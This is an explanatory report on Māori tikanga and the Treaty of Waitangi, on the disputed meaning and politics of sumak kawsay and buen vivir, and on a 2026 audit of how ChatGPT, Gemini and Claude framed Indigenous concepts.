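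Hobson's Pledge, a group that campaigns against separate Māori political rights, replies that the chiefs knew what they were giving up. It cites the missionary William Colenso's account of the debate on 5 February 1840. According to Colenso, the chief Te Kemara told the governor that he was not pleased with him, and dreaded a governor placed high above him. Te Kemara still signed the next day. His speech shows that he recognised the danger of subordination, but he may have signed because someone had assured him it would not happen. The group also quotes chiefs at a conference that the governor of the day called in 1860, during a war. The historian Paul Moon also rejected the Tribunal's finding.

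The Tribunal found that northern chiefs did not agree to cede sovereignty in February 1840, but it expressly left open how and when the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises now. Christopher Finlayson, then the minister for Treaty negotiations, said that the Crown's sovereignty was not in question, and New Zealand's courts treat Parliament as supreme. An answer can therefore include the Tribunal's finding without suggesting that the Crown has no legal authority today.

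### Tikanga in the state's law

The best-known case on tikanga, Peter Ellis's appeal, had no Māori parties. Ellis, a childcare worker convicted in 1993 of sexually abusing children, died in 2019 before the Supreme Court could hear his appeal. An appeal normally lapses when the appellant dies, but judges may let it continue. At the first hearing, the court asked whether tikanga was relevant. In *Statement of Tikanga*, Mead and Temara (2020) then explained that a wrong leaves an imbalance that needs resolving across generations, so a person's death does not end the matter.

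In *Ellis v R* (2022), all five judges of the Supreme Court of New Zealand agreed that the common law had recognised tikanga and would continue to do so where relevant. They split three to two on letting the appeal proceed. Kent McNeil notes in ABlawg's *Tikanga Maori* that three judges made that decision depend on the interests of justice, an ordinary common-law test. In a separate judgment, the court unanimously quashed the convictions. Summaries that credit tikanga alone with clearing Ellis are wrong, because tikanga helped decide only whether the court would hear the appeal.

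The Law Association argued that a criminal appeal was poorly suited to deciding the place of tikanga in New Zealand law. According to LawFuel's *Tikanga, Ellis, and a Legal Earthquake*, the legal scholar Peter Watts complained that neither side had raised tikanga and warned of constitutional consequences, since the court's majority had made tikanga potentially relevant to any question of common law or statutory interpretation.

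Parliament has used tikanga too. In 2014 it ended the national park status of Te Urewera, the forested homeland of Tūhoe, and gave the land the rights and duties of a legal person. Tūhoe appoint six of the nine members of its board, and the Crown appoints three. In 2017 Parliament also made the Whanganui River a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua, an indivisible whole from the mountains to the sea, including its metaphysical elements. Two people act for the river, one nominated by iwi and one by the Crown.

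Whanganui iwi regard the Whanganui River as an ancestor, a relationship of whakapapa (genealogy) that existed long before a 2017 law made the river a legal person. Legal personhood is a Western legal device that also lets companies own property and sue. Writing that "New Zealand made the river a person because Māori believe it is one" therefore confuses the river's legal status with the iwi's relationship to it. The law also left existing private property rights in place and gave nobody ownership of the water.

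High Court decisions from 2026 show the variety of uses that tikanga now has:

- In February families from Ruapuke Island, south of the South Island, kept their customary title to the surrounding sea under a stricter law, as described in Te Ao Māori News' *High Court reaffirms customary marine title for Ruapuke Island under tougher law* (2026). They had to prove that they had held the area in accordance with tikanga since 1840.
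- In March the court reinstated a member of Parliament whom Te Pāti Māori, a political party, had expelled. The party's constitution contains tikanga concepts, and according to Te Ao Māori News' *High Court rules Mariameno Kapa-Kingi expulsion from Te Pāti Māori unlawful* (2026), the judge held that its leaders had to apply them.
- In a ruling that became public in August, the court found that Rotorua's council had broken the law by approving a sewerage pipeline past Rotokākahi, a tapu, Māori-owned lake, without properly consulting its governing board. Te Ao Māori News' *‘Grave concern’ ignored* (2026) adds that the judge did not make the council reconsider, because the scheme, which cost about $30 million, was already in place.

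### Should state courts decide what tikanga is?

Māori lawyers and scholars are divided on this. The Māori Law Society took part in Ellis, and Joseph Williams, a Māori judge on the case, had earlier described tikanga as the first law of Aotearoa (New Zealand). The commission also accepted that the two systems already interact and focused on how they could do so without damaging either. It recommended drawing on pūkenga, recognised experts in tikanga, and considered options such as a specialist panel in the High Court.

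Annette Sykes, a lawyer and member of the commission's expert advisory group, wrote a 2021 article titled "The myth of tikanga in the Pākehā law" (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent). Moana Jackson, who had proposed a separate Māori justice system in the 1980s, warned that "rights" and "title" mean something different in tikanga, where an individual's entitlements exist within a collective. A judge who uses these words in their ordinary legal sense can reduce tikanga to a weaker kind of property law.

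The sceptics have a strong historical example in the Native Land Court, which from 1864 named individual "owners" of land that had belonged to groups. In *He aha te tikanga Maori* (1998), the legal historian David Williams calls the result a "peculiar version of Maori custom". Expert advice may reduce the risk of repeating this, but a state judge would still make the final decision in court.

The same disagreement arises over government as a whole. Matike Mai Aotearoa, a working group that Jackson convened and Mutu chaired, held 252 meetings with Māori communities and offered six constitutional models in its 2016 report. Most have a rangatiratanga sphere in which Māori govern themselves, a kāwanatanga sphere for the Crown, and a "relational sphere" for joint decisions. In one model, iwi, hapū and the Crown decide everything together in a single assembly, while in another they have separate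 assemblies and no joint body. The group presented the models as possibilities for discussion, and no government has adopted any of them.

David Seymour, leader of the ACT party and of Ngāpuhi descent, proposed a very different approach in his Treaty Principles Bill. It would have affirmed the government's full power to govern and equality before the law, and recognised distinct rights for hapū and iwi only where a Treaty settlement had provided them. Tens of thousands of people marched against it, and Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025.

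The argument continued after the vote. In December 2025 the Tribunal reported on events in the north after 1840 and, according to Te Ao Māori News (2025), recommended a law requiring councils to make partnership agreements with Māori. In February 2026 the cabinet agreed to repeal or weaken references to the Treaty in 18 statutes. The Tribunal found that this breached the Treaty's principles and asked for a pause (Otago Daily Times, *Waitangi Tribunal issues scathing report into govt’s Treaty reforms*). Paul Goldsmith, the justice minister, denied that the changes weakened any obligation and said they would make the law more consistent. The Tribunal's recommendations do not bind the government.

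### What an informed answer needs

There is no published test of language models on tikanga. The nearest evidence is *LIBRA* (2025), which measured bias and knowledge of local words in a New Zealand setting. All the models tested, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, scored low on non-English local words, but these models are now old.

"Environmental stewardship" is a poor translation of kaitiakitanga because it leaves out kinship, authority and use of the land. McCully Matiu, an elder, and Mutu explain that kaitiaki were traditionally spirits, often in the form of fish, trees or reptiles, and that people act as kaitiaki because they are related to these spirits. Amoamo distinguishes the hospitality of letting a related hapū fish from the authority to act as kaitiaki of those waters. Caring for a place can also require people to use it, even where a conservationist might want to keep them out.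 Mead, Temara and their colleague Wiremu Doherty say that the descendants of Te Urewera must be seen to draw resources from it, or its mauri will die.

An informed answer should also name the hapū or iwi whose practice it describes, or state that it covers only concepts most groups share. It should use tapu, mana and utu to explain how someone reaches a decision, because a list of definitions doesn't show who has the authority to decide. On the Treaty, it should give both kāwanatanga and sovereignty, identify the text each comes from, and apply the 2014 finding only to the north in 1840. Its account of the past should include conquest and slavery as well as the ways people made peace. It should date any statement about current law, because the rules for customary marine title changed between the Ruapuke families' first victory in August 2025 and their second six months later.

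## What are sumak kawsay and buen vivir, and who disputes their meaning?

The Kichwa phrase sumak kawsay is hard to translate, and the choice of words has political consequences. Kawsay means life or existence, and sumak covers what is good, beautiful, harmonious and complete. The Jesuit anthropologist Xavier Albó took the related Aymara phrase, suma qamaña, to imply knowing how to live together and support one another. The drafters of Ecuador's constitution translated sumak kawsay as buen vivir, and Bolivia's drafters translated suma qamaña as vivir bien. The usual English translation, "living well", suggests personal comfort and loses the ideas of completeness and living together.

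Hidalgo-Capitán and Cubillo-Guevara (2014) report in *Seis debates abiertos sobre el sumak kawsay* that most writers who defend Indigenous claims prefer to translate sumak kawsay as "life in plenitude". The Kichwa leaders Luis Macas and Nina Pacari equate buen vivir with a different Kichwa phrase, alli kawsay, because alli means good but not complete. Critics who share their view see buen vivir as sumak kawsay without its spiritual part. But Carlos Viteri Gualinga, the Amazonian Kichwa anthropologist who did most to make the idea known, used sumak kawsay and alli kawsay interchangeably in 2000 and translated both as "buen vivir", years before the state adopted that translation.

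### Sarayaku, before the constitution

Viteri Gualinga comes from Sarayaku, a Kichwa community of about 1,200 people on the Bobonaza river. *El sumak kawsay genuino como fenómeno social amazónico ecuatoriano* (Cubillo-Guevara and Hidalgo-Capitán, 2015) traces the political idea to discussions there around 1990. Aid agencies had recently introduced the term "sustainable development", which a United Nations commission had popularised in its 1987 Brundtland report. People in Sarayaku objected that the term treated nature as a thing, while they saw the forest as a living place they shared with spirits.

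The regional Indigenous organisation, OPIP, set out an alternative in its 1992 Plan Amazanga, whose main author was Viteri Gualinga's brother Alfredo. The plan had three principles. Sumak allpa, "land without evil", governs how people use their territory. Sumak kawsay governs how people treat one another, based on equality and reciprocity. The third principle concerns knowledge and understanding. According to the plan, there is no sumak kawsay without sumak allpa, so the idea depended from the start on having a territory.

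Viteri Gualinga (2002) took the argument to academics in *Visión indígena del desarrollo en la Amazonía*, which they had already passed around as photocopies. He wrote that Indigenous societies do not define wealth and poverty by possessions and have no concept of development, meaning a path everyone must follow from an undeveloped state to a developed one. The Kichwa of his province recognise a kind of poverty called mútsui, in which a family lacks its basic crops, usually after a flood or because it planted in the wrong places. A family can be in mútsui even when hunting and fishing are good, but the condition is temporary because neighbours share. He blamed development for chronic poverty, and named oil drilling, new settlers and state schooling among the forces that had reduced people's land and their ability to provide for themselves.

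In the essay, Viteri Gualinga criticised Indigenous leaders for adopting the vocabulary of development, but he did not want his people's philosophy shielded from change. He approved of air transport, community tourism and small Indigenous banks, provided that communities kept the resources they depended on. He called the idea a category "en permanente construcción" (permanently under construction).

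His unpublished 2003 thesis, which Cubillo-Guevara and Hidalgo-Capitán summarise, describes the daily practice. A household lives from its garden, the forest and the rivers, and takes only what it needs. Generosity earns prestige, and people must accept gifts because refusing them causes conflict. Everyone owes labour to the minga, communal work on projects such as irrigation canals. In Sarayaku, women traditionally grow the crops and brew manioc beer, while men hunt, fish and build. A description that mentions only harmony leaves out these obligations and this division of work.

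### What the two constitutions provide

Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador in 2007 and called an assembly to write a new constitution. His party's programme already mentioned buen vivir. CONAIE, the national Indigenous confederation, demonstrated outside the assembly and asked for a "post-capitalist" society with an economy based on sumak kawsay. The assembly's committee on development looked for wording that both sides could accept, and defined development as a process for achieving buen vivir. Two Amazonian Kichwa members, Mónica Chuji and César Grefa, kept arguing for the Kichwa phrase, sumak kawsay, and the final text uses both terms.

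The constitution of Ecuador (2008) opens with a decision to build a society "in diversity and in harmony with nature" in order to achieve sumak kawsay. The articles that matter most here are these:

- **Article 14** recognises people's right to a healthy, ecologically balanced environment that guarantees sustainability and buen vivir, with "sumak kawsay" as a gloss.
- **Article 71** gives nature, or Pacha Mama (Mother Earth), a right to respect for its existence and its life cycles. Any person or community in Ecuador can call on the authorities to enforce it.
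- **Article 72** gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation owed to people.
- **Article 73** requires the state to restrict activities that could cause extinctions, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles.
- **Article 74** of the *Constitution of the Republic of Ecuador* gives people and communities a right to benefit from natural wealth so that they can enjoy buen vivir.
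- **Article 257** lets areas with an Indigenous or Afro-Ecuadorian majority become self-governing territories if two-thirds of voters agree. It does not mention sumak kawsay, but it bears on who controls a territory.
- **Article 275** defines the "development regime" as the economic, political, cultural and environmental systems that should bring about sumak kawsay, and tells the state to plan development.

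Buen vivir is also the heading of a chapter of social rights in Ecuador's constitution, which begins with water and food. The phrase therefore covers both a right to drinking water and a rejection of the Western idea of progress, and much of the later argument over its meaning comes from that breadth.

Bolivia's 2009 constitution is less specific. Article 8 adopts suma qamaña as one of several ethical principles, alongside the Quechua maxim against laziness, lying and theft and Guaraní ideas such as ñandereko, a harmonious life. The constitution does not give nature rights; a separate law granted them in 2010. Article 313 makes vivir bien an aim of the economy and lists the industrial development of natural resources as one way to reach it.

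### Three readings

Almost everyone who writes about sumak kawsay would agree that it means living in harmony with nature and other people. Hidalgo-Capitán and Cubillo-Guevara observe that these writers agree on almost nothing else. They sort the literature into three currents, but acknowledge that some writers don't fit well into any of them and might reject the label they are given.

| | Indigenist | Socialist | Post-development |
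|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred term | Sumak kawsay | Socialism of sumak kawsay | Buen vivir |
| The state | Peoples should govern themselves | The state should plan and redistribute | Citizens should help decide what the term means |
| Growth and development | Development is a foreign idea; communities should be self-sufficient | A new kind of development should replace capitalism | No single path suits every society |
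| Nature | A living world with spirits and deities | Important, but secondary to equality | Its preservation is central |

"Indigenist" here means defending the claims of Indigenous peoples within existing states, which non-Indigenous people can also do. Indigenists include Macas, Pacari, the Aymara thinker Simón Yampara, and David Choquehuanca, a former foreign minister of Bolivia. Their critics on the left accuse them of "pachamamismo", or invoking Mother Earth to avoid hard questions about the economy. Yet the Indigenist texts are often directly political. The anthology *Sumak Kawsay Yuyay* (Hidalgo-Capitán, Guillén and Deleg, 2014) opens with a sentence by Franco Viteri Gualinga, president of Sarayaku in 2003, who called freedom the final purpose of sumak kawsay.

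The socialist reading had the closest ties to government. René Ramírez, who ran Ecuador's planning agency, wrote of "republican bio-socialism", and Bolivia's vice-president, Álvaro García Linera, wrote of "communitarian socialism". Their opponents accused both governments of neglecting Indigenous demands and defending extractivism, the large-scale export of raw materials such as oil and minerals.

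Alberto Acosta and the Uruguayan researcher Eduardo Gudynas are the best-known post-development authors. Acosta was Correa's energy minister and the first president of the constituent assembly, but later broke with Correa and ran against him for president. He describes buen vivir as a utopia that people still have to build, with contributions from workers, women, ecologists and others as well as Indigenous peoples. Each society could have its own version. Indigenist critics such as Atawallpa Oviedo object that this mixture distorts the ancestral idea. Defenders of the mixture answer that it lets other citizens adopt the idea without adopting Indigenous beliefs.

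These groups disagree about who has the authority to define sumak kawsay, so a moderate-sounding definition can still favor one of them. An answer that puts the planning ministry in charge favors the socialist position, and one that calls buen vivir an open-ended project for all citizens favors Acosta's position.

### Did intellectuals invent it?

In *Discursos “pachamamistas” versus políticas desarrollistas*, the anthropologist Viola Recasens (2014) considers sumak kawsay an "invented tradition", the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for new practices that claim a largely fictitious continuity with the past. Viola Recasens points out that the many ethnographies of Andean communities written before 2000 do not mention the concept. In his account, intellectuals, NGOs and foreign consultants idealised Andean village life and turned it into an alternative to development.

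Viola Recasens's main example is a 2001 Bolivian anthology edited by the philosopher Javier Medina. It draws on Carl Jung, the Kabbalah and the Gaia hypothesis, but has almost no ethnography or data on land and incomes. It also reprints Chief Seattle's environmental letter, whose ecological passages Ted Perry added around 1970. Viola Recasens also asks which Indigenous people the literature describes. In Bolivia's 2001 census, 53% of those over 15 who identified as Quechua or Aymara lived in towns and cities. Many others are evangelical Christians, who may be uncomfortable with offerings to Mother Earth. He adds that farmers usually care more about whether a development project works than about its philosophy.

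Some evidence from his opponents supports him. Cubillo-Guevara and Hidalgo-Capitán report that when advisers proposed putting sumak kawsay in the constitution, at least one leader of the Indigenous movement asked what it was. They know of no use of suma qamaña as a concept before the 2000s, although Yampara has recorded similar words in an Aymara wedding blessing. The Aymara lawyer Idón Chivi recalls that the idea came out of a debate in the late 1990s about a government slogan, "to live better".

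They reply that the critics looked mainly at the Andes, while the idea came from the Amazon. Besides the Plan Amazanga, they cite a 1993 text in which Viteri Gualinga already used the phrase, spelled "sumac causai". Anthropologists had also described equivalents among neighbouring peoples, such as shiir waras among the Achuar in 1986. On this view, Sarayaku's people gave a name and a theory to a way of life they already had because outsiders were proposing to replace it.

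The reply is convincing for the Amazon but much weaker for the Andes, where it accepts that Andean thinkers reworked the idea. Even for Sarayaku, the written evidence begins in 1992, and the reply quotes the plan from a later work. Its suggestion that the phrase may be centuries old is based on the community's oral tradition. It also accepts that anthropologists and aid workers influenced how Amazonian thinkers systematised the idea. The common description of sumak kawsay as an "ancient Andean philosophy" therefore goes beyond the evidence, and its best-documented origin is in the Amazon. Amazonian peoples did not traditionally invoke Pachamama, an Andean deity, though Sarayaku has done so in recent years.

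The rights of nature have a separate history. Viola Recasens connects them with deep ecology, a Western movement that values nature independently of human needs, and cites press reports that North American conservationists advising Acosta drafted the articles. Gudynas thinks that influence was smaller and points to earlier Ecuadorian examples. Either way, Indigenous organisations have usually demanded control of their territories, including how resources are used, whereas conservationists have sometimes expelled people to create parks. Article 71 could conflict with article 74 if a community wanted to log or mine.

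### Plans, oil and Yasuní

Ecuador's development plan for 2007–2010 defined development as the achievement of buen vivir for everyone. Two "national plans for buen vivir" followed, for 2009–2013 and 2013–2017. Correa's government increased public spending, much of it funded by oil revenue, and the official poverty rate fell from about 37% in 2007 to about 22% in 2017. His supporters could point out that the constitution requires the state to eliminate poverty. Pablo Dávalos, an economist who had advised the Indigenous movement while the constitution was being drafted, called buen vivir a new name for the same old discourse of development. Viola Recasens, citing Gudynas, reports that nearly 70% of a $415 million agricultural subsidy package went on chemical inputs. A 2009 law encouraged large-scale mining, and in 2012 the government signed a contract with a Chinese-owned company for Mirador,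 an open-pit copper mine in the Amazonian south-east, despite opposition from Shuar organisations.

The best-known test was Yasuní, an Amazonian national park that is home to the Waorani and two groups that avoid outside contact. About a fifth of Ecuador's known oil reserves lay beneath the park. In 2007 Correa offered to leave this oil in the ground if foreign donors paid about half of what it would have earned, an amount later set at $3.6 billion. Donors had paid only about $13 million by August 2013, when he ended the initiative. The constitution prohibits oil extraction in protected areas unless the National Assembly declares it to be in the national interest, and the Assembly did so that October. Viteri Gualinga, by then a legislator for Correa's party, chaired the committee that recommended the declaration. Readers therefore can't determine what sumak kawsay requires in practice just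 from knowing that an author is Kichwa, or even that he first published the phrase.

Campaigners collected hundreds of thousands of signatures for a referendum, but the electoral authorities rejected so many of them in 2014 that the petition failed. Oil production in Block 43, the disputed field, began in 2016. The Constitutional Court eventually allowed the vote, and on 20 August 2023 about 59% of voters chose to keep the field's oil in the ground. Waorani leaders had campaigned for that result, while some Waorani communities near the wells wanted to keep the jobs and services that the oil industry provided. The court had given the state a year to withdraw. As the deadline passed in August 2024, the government closed the first of more than 240 wells and said closing the rest would take about five years.

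Courts have sometimes enforced these principles when governments did not. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Ecuador had let an oil company onto Sarayaku's land without consulting the community. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature to stop mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest in the north-west. President Daniel Noboa later merged the environment ministry into the ministry for energy and mines and asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution. In November 2025 about 62% of voters rejected the assembly, so the 2008 constitution stayed in force.

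### Why "sustainable development" is the wrong translation

The Brundtland report defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. A government can pursue that aim while making every decision in the capital and treating a forest purely as a resource. Sarayaku's thinkers developed their alternative in opposition to this concept, because they wanted a say over their own territory and did not see the forest as a stock to manage. Viteri Gualinga later mocked "sustainability" as a cliché for putting a price on every living thing.

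The two ideas still overlap. Viteri Gualinga himself headed part of his essay "an Indigenous concept of sustainability", and article 3 requires the Ecuadorian state to promote sustainable development so that people can reach buen vivir. But that makes sustainable development a means to buen vivir, so an answer that treats them as synonyms replaces the goal with the state's means of reaching it, much as the models Rivas tested did when he asked them for policies.

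A good answer makes clear that the meaning is disputed and attributes each definition to the people who hold it. It distinguishes the life that Sarayaku's authors described from the constitutional principle and from the programme of Correa's government, since a criticism of one may not apply to the others. It also distinguishes Kichwa from Aymara usage, and the Amazon from the Andes. If it mentions that Ecuador gave rights to nature, it should also mention the drilling and mining that continued afterwards, and give the date of the Yasuní vote, because closing the wells will take years.

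## How did ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about sumak kawsay?

In April 2026 Rivas, of FLACSO Ecuador, a graduate school of social sciences, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about sumak kawsay and three other disputed Ecuadorian subjects. He describes a gap between the models' critical explanations of sumak kawsay and the ordinary state policies they proposed for it. He calls this gap "automated epistemic translation" and sees in it a new kind of colonial power over knowledge. His quotations are fair evidence that the gap exists, but much weaker evidence for his explanation.

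### How the audit worked

For each subject, Rivas chose two competing descriptions. He expected that any answer would have to be organised around one of them, with the other secondary.

| Subject | One description | The rival description |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to mining in the Cordillera del Cóndor, and Cuenca's popular vote | Natural resource | Living territory |
| The Indigenous uprisings of October 2019 and June 2022 | Social protest | Plurinational mandate |
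| Sumak kawsay in the constitution | Sustainable development with a cultural focus | An alternative to development itself |
| Media treatment of Indigenous leaders as criminals | Social leader | Territorial authority with self-determination |

"Plurinational" refers to a state made up of several nations, among them Indigenous peoples who govern themselves.

He wrote three prompts on each subject. A descriptive prompt asked the model to explain or analyse it. A contrastive prompt stated both descriptions and asked for an analysis from each. A third prompt asked for recommendations or a look ahead. Four subjects, three prompts and three models gave 36 answers. He used new free accounts with no settings to keep a user's history from affecting the results, and ran each prompt at least twice per model. He reports that the repeats differed in wording but not in their patterns, and he did not count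 them in the 36. The article gives the models' product names but no version numbers. The exact prompts and model specifications are in a separate annex.

Rivas analyzed the answers using a form of critical discourse analysis adapted from the linguist Norman Fairclough. The analyst examines a text's vocabulary, assumptions and expressions of certainty, then considers how it was produced and what power relations it reflects. Rivas could not see how the companies had trained their models, so he inferred shared conditions of production from patterns common to the three models' answers.

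This method suits the study of how an answer builds its account, but it cannot establish how often models do something. Rivas says that frequency does not interest him, yet he writes that policy answers fall back on the state "almost invariably" and that models "rarely" attribute Western ideas to a culture. The article contains no counts to support these claims about frequency.

### From describing to proposing

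No model explicitly reduced sumak kawsay to sustainable development. Claude wrote that equating the two was "the last gesture of colonialism". Gemini called sumak kawsay "intrinsically post-developmentalist". ChatGPT described the differences between sumak kawsay and development as "ontological, epistemological, teleological", meaning they concern what exists, how people know it and what purposes they pursue. Rivas prints the answers in Spanish, and the English quotations here are translations.

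In their policy answers, all three models proposed alternatives to GDP, land-use planning by river basin, participatory budgets, governance round tables and citizens' assemblies within the state. Claude also proposed "Indigenous territorial districts" with their own legislative, judicial and administrative powers, and "bottom-up planning from the territory". Rivas considers these proposals substantive and well argued. But he objects that districts, powers and planning all belong to the liberal state, whose logic the same models had just criticised, and he calls this pattern assimilation.

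The evidence for this is limited. Only three of the 36 answers are policy answers about sumak kawsay, one from each model. The article identifies quotations only from Claude's answer, so readers have to rely on its summary for the other two. Claude's line about colonialism also came from the contrastive prompt, which set sumak kawsay against sustainable development, so Claude was partly developing an opposition that the user had supplied.

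The main text does not specify whether the three prompts on a subject shared a conversation. If they did, Claude's criticism appeared earlier in the conversation in which it proposed the policies, and the gap between the two is striking. Otherwise, Claude could not have taken the criticism into account when it proposed them.

### Living territory and "radical" politics

In the second pattern, ontological negation, a model can describe a reality but does not reason from it. Given the contrastive prompt on mining, ChatGPT described territory as "a living web of relations" among humans, spirits, waters, mountains and memories. When Rivas asked it simply what had happened, it called the same land a "biodiverse zone", a "fragile ecosystem" and "protected areas". He distinguishes between reporting that the forest is a living being for Amazonian peoples and reasoning from the premise that it is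 one, and he found no answer that reasoned from that premise.

Encyclopedias don't usually reason from the beliefs they describe either. An article on Easter only reports that Christians believe in the resurrection, and few readers would call that a denial of Christianity. The comparison is less apt in Ecuador, where nature has constitutional rights, so an answer about a mine there can treat a river or forest as a holder of rights without adopting anyone's beliefs about spirits.

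Rivas's third pattern, hierarchization, is clearest in the answers about the uprisings. ChatGPT described them as "episodes of social mobilisation", named the end of fuel subsidies as the main cause, and attributed their resolution to direct talks between the government and CONAIE. Gemini wrote of "mass protests" against economic measures. Both mentioned the plurinational account, but presented it as an interpretation held by Indigenous organisations, and the account of protest and negotiation as a plain description of events.

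In its contrastive answer, ChatGPT called the plurinational framework "more radical in constitutional terms". This is a poor description because Article 1 of Ecuador's constitution defines the country as plurinational. A writer can reasonably say that an Indigenous organisation has a radical view of what plurinationality requires, but calling the framework itself radical makes an existing constitutional principle look like a demand from outside.

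When Rivas asked about future uprisings, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended human rights protocols, permanent dialogue and stronger democratic institutions, and treated Indigenous self-government as something to incorporate. Claude analysed this ranking of frameworks more openly. It also recommended that the state not use emergency powers as its first response to protest. Rivas considers even that recommendation to be within the liberal state, but following it would matter to protesters, whatever theory of the state it comes from.

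### Which ideas get a cultural label

Rivas calls the fourth pattern folklorization: a model acknowledges an idea but presents it as part of a particular group's culture, so that it is no longer used to analyse anything else. Gemini introduced sumak kawsay as born of "the worldview of the original peoples of the Andes". Claude attributed it to the worldview of the Quechua peoples, and ChatGPT called it a conception of Andean Indigenous origin. In answers about Indigenous leaders, the models described territorial authority as part of "customary law" or "ancestral traditions".

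The models rarely labelled Western ideas in the same way. They presented them as neutral description, calling nature a resource without adding "according to the Western worldview" and describing individual rights without attributing them to the nation-state's own law. Each attribution of sumak kawsay might be harmless alone, but a reader who sees only Indigenous ideas labelled this way learns to treat them as beliefs and Western ideas as facts.

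Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. One category is the default and needs no signal, while speakers explicitly mark the others (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, 2026). Researchers have found it in models' output about many cultures. *CULTURE-GEN* (2024) reports that models often put the word "traditional" before things from African-Islamic and Asian countries. They also explained things in parentheses, as though the reader would not know them.

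*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) measured a related asymmetry. Five models wrote interviews between a reporter and local people, using 4,000 prompts spread evenly over ten countries. Another model, checked against two human annotators, classified whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of the interviews set in the United States, 57% of those set in Mexico and 73% of those set in Papua New Guinea. For all five models, the share was lowest for the United States and highest for Papua New Guinea. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study compares countries rather than Indigenous peoples.

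A more recent paper, *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026), comes closer to what Rivas describes. It used Claude to score 280 conversations about the Middle East, on a scale from 0 to 3, for seven features that the critic Edward Said had identified in Western writing about the region. GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B, a small model built in Abu Dhabi, each got its highest score for using Western frameworks as if they were simply analysis (2.49 and 2.58, respectively). No independent human coder checked the scores, and the conversations date from October 2024 to January 2025.

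None of these studies covers sumak kawsay, but they found the same asymmetry with other methods, regions and models, which makes it the most credible of Rivas's findings.

Attribution is still useful, because an answer without it would hide the disagreement over what sumak kawsay means. But the kind of attribution matters. "Carlos Viteri Gualinga argued in 2002" presents a thinker's argument, which a reader can accept or reject, while "in the Andean worldview" presents a custom. An answer could also identify which tradition the idea of nature as a resource comes from, at least when it discusses that idea alongside sumak kawsay.

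The labels were also geographically doubtful. Rivas calls them technically correct, but none of the three introductions he quotes mentions the Amazon, where the political idea has its best-documented origin. He was auditing for subtle translation in answers that contain no false statement, and he overlooked this ordinary factual weakness.

### What "automated epistemic translation" means

Rivas combines the four patterns into one concept, automated epistemic translation. A model takes an idea from outside the dominant way of knowing and fits it into an answer that seems to welcome the difference but relies on the logic that the idea criticises. He specifies that "translates" describes the effect of the text and that the software intends nothing.

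He separates three levels at which this happens:

1. **Available vocabulary.** The models can produce terms such as "relational ontology" and "epistemic violence" when a prompt calls for them.
2. **Citation.** They attribute the criticism to someone else, for example the Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar, and do not argue from it themselves.
3. **Operative logic.** When they have to recommend something, they reason from the nation-state, numerical indicators and technical planning.

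All three models would therefore probably do well on a test that only checked vocabulary, such as whether an answer mentions Pachamama, the rights of nature or the critique of development. Rivas's third level concerns whether these ideas affect the advice the models give. This is a useful addition to the study of models, whether or not one accepts the theory around it.

Shahid measured a similar mismatch. In 123 of 140 conversations, GPT-4 acknowledged the Middle East's diversity and then analysed "Middle Eastern societies" as a unit. The acknowledgement did not affect the analysis, much as the critique of development did not affect the policies for sumak kawsay.

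The translation scholar Lawrence Venuti distinguished domesticating translations, which read smoothly because they remove what is foreign, from foreignizing ones, which keep some of it even when that makes them harder to read. A human translator chooses between them and can answer for the choice. Rivas argues that a model domesticates by default and that no translator is accountable for the result. He thinks a legitimate translation between cultures would let the other culture's framework change the outcome.

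Rivas presents this as a new form of colonial power over knowledge. Universities and newspapers once excluded or silenced Indigenous thought, and people could identify and challenge them. A model includes Indigenous thought while neutralising it, and can even reproduce criticism of this process. Writing in an issue of the journal Chasqui that marks a century of research on propaganda, Rivas argues that this influence is more effective than propaganda because it needs no false statement that anyone could refute.

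The claim of novelty is hard to sustain because inclusion through translation was already common. Rojas-Lizana (2021), in *Fallas epistemológicas en la traducción inglesa del pensamiento decolonial y no-colonial latinoamericano*, found modern Western assumptions in academic articles and in English translations of the preambles to Ecuador's and Bolivia's constitutions. Those translations, which came from the Max Planck Institute, recast sumak kawsay and suma qamaña without the use of a chatbot. Rivas himself cites the anthropologist Talal Asad, who wrote in 1986 that translators tend to bend weaker languages towards stronger ones. Models may do this faster and for far more readers.

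### Where the models differed

The three models' answers were more alike than different. ChatGPT and Gemini showed the four patterns fairly uniformly. Claude explained the criticism of development in more theoretical depth and mentioned the "biocentric turn" in Ecuador's constitution, its move towards placing living nature at the centre. Rivas takes this as a sign that the companies' post-training choices affect how models handle such ideas.

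Claude also sometimes acknowledged the difficulty. Before making recommendations about mining, it wrote that any recommendations would already include one of the two frameworks and that no neutral position existed. It then made recommendations within existing institutions and left deeper change to "the affected communities" and to judges who "dare to apply the Constitution". ChatGPT and Gemini gave no such warning, and their answers shifted between frameworks without marking the change.

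Claude's warning is somewhat useful to readers because it shows that the recommendations rest on a choice. Rivas gives it little credit because the recommendations stayed much the same. His comparison of the models is based on a small sample of twelve answers from each.

The contrastive prompts produced the main exception to Rivas's thesis. When a prompt stated the Indigenous framework explicitly, all three models could analyse the subject competently from within it, and the translation partly stopped. Rivas calls this an "economy of friction", in which users who already know the alternative can obtain it and everyone else receives the dominant account. He treats these prompts as a check on his design because they show where the effect does not occur. They show that the models can use the framework when instructed to, but reveal little about what a model would do unprompted.

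*Same question, different history* (2026) found a similar inequality between users when it examined how models credit disputed inventions. Models named the famous English-language figures in almost any language, but were more likely to name a less powerful country's claimant when asked in that claimant's language. A person who speaks only English would therefore tend to get the most Anglocentric version.

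The nearest parallel on development is *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026). McKenna and Tshuma asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot four questions, including "How can African countries achieve development?", between September 2025 and February 2026. They conclude that the answers failed to consider explanations of the world economic order from the global South. Every question used or implied the word "development", and the answers largely accepted that framing. The answers in Rivas's study contained far more unprompted criticism of development, perhaps because so much writing about sumak kawsay criticizes it. Both studies are small and qualitative, and McKenna and Tshuma call their findings suggestive rather than definitive.

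### Does a policy answer prove assimilation?

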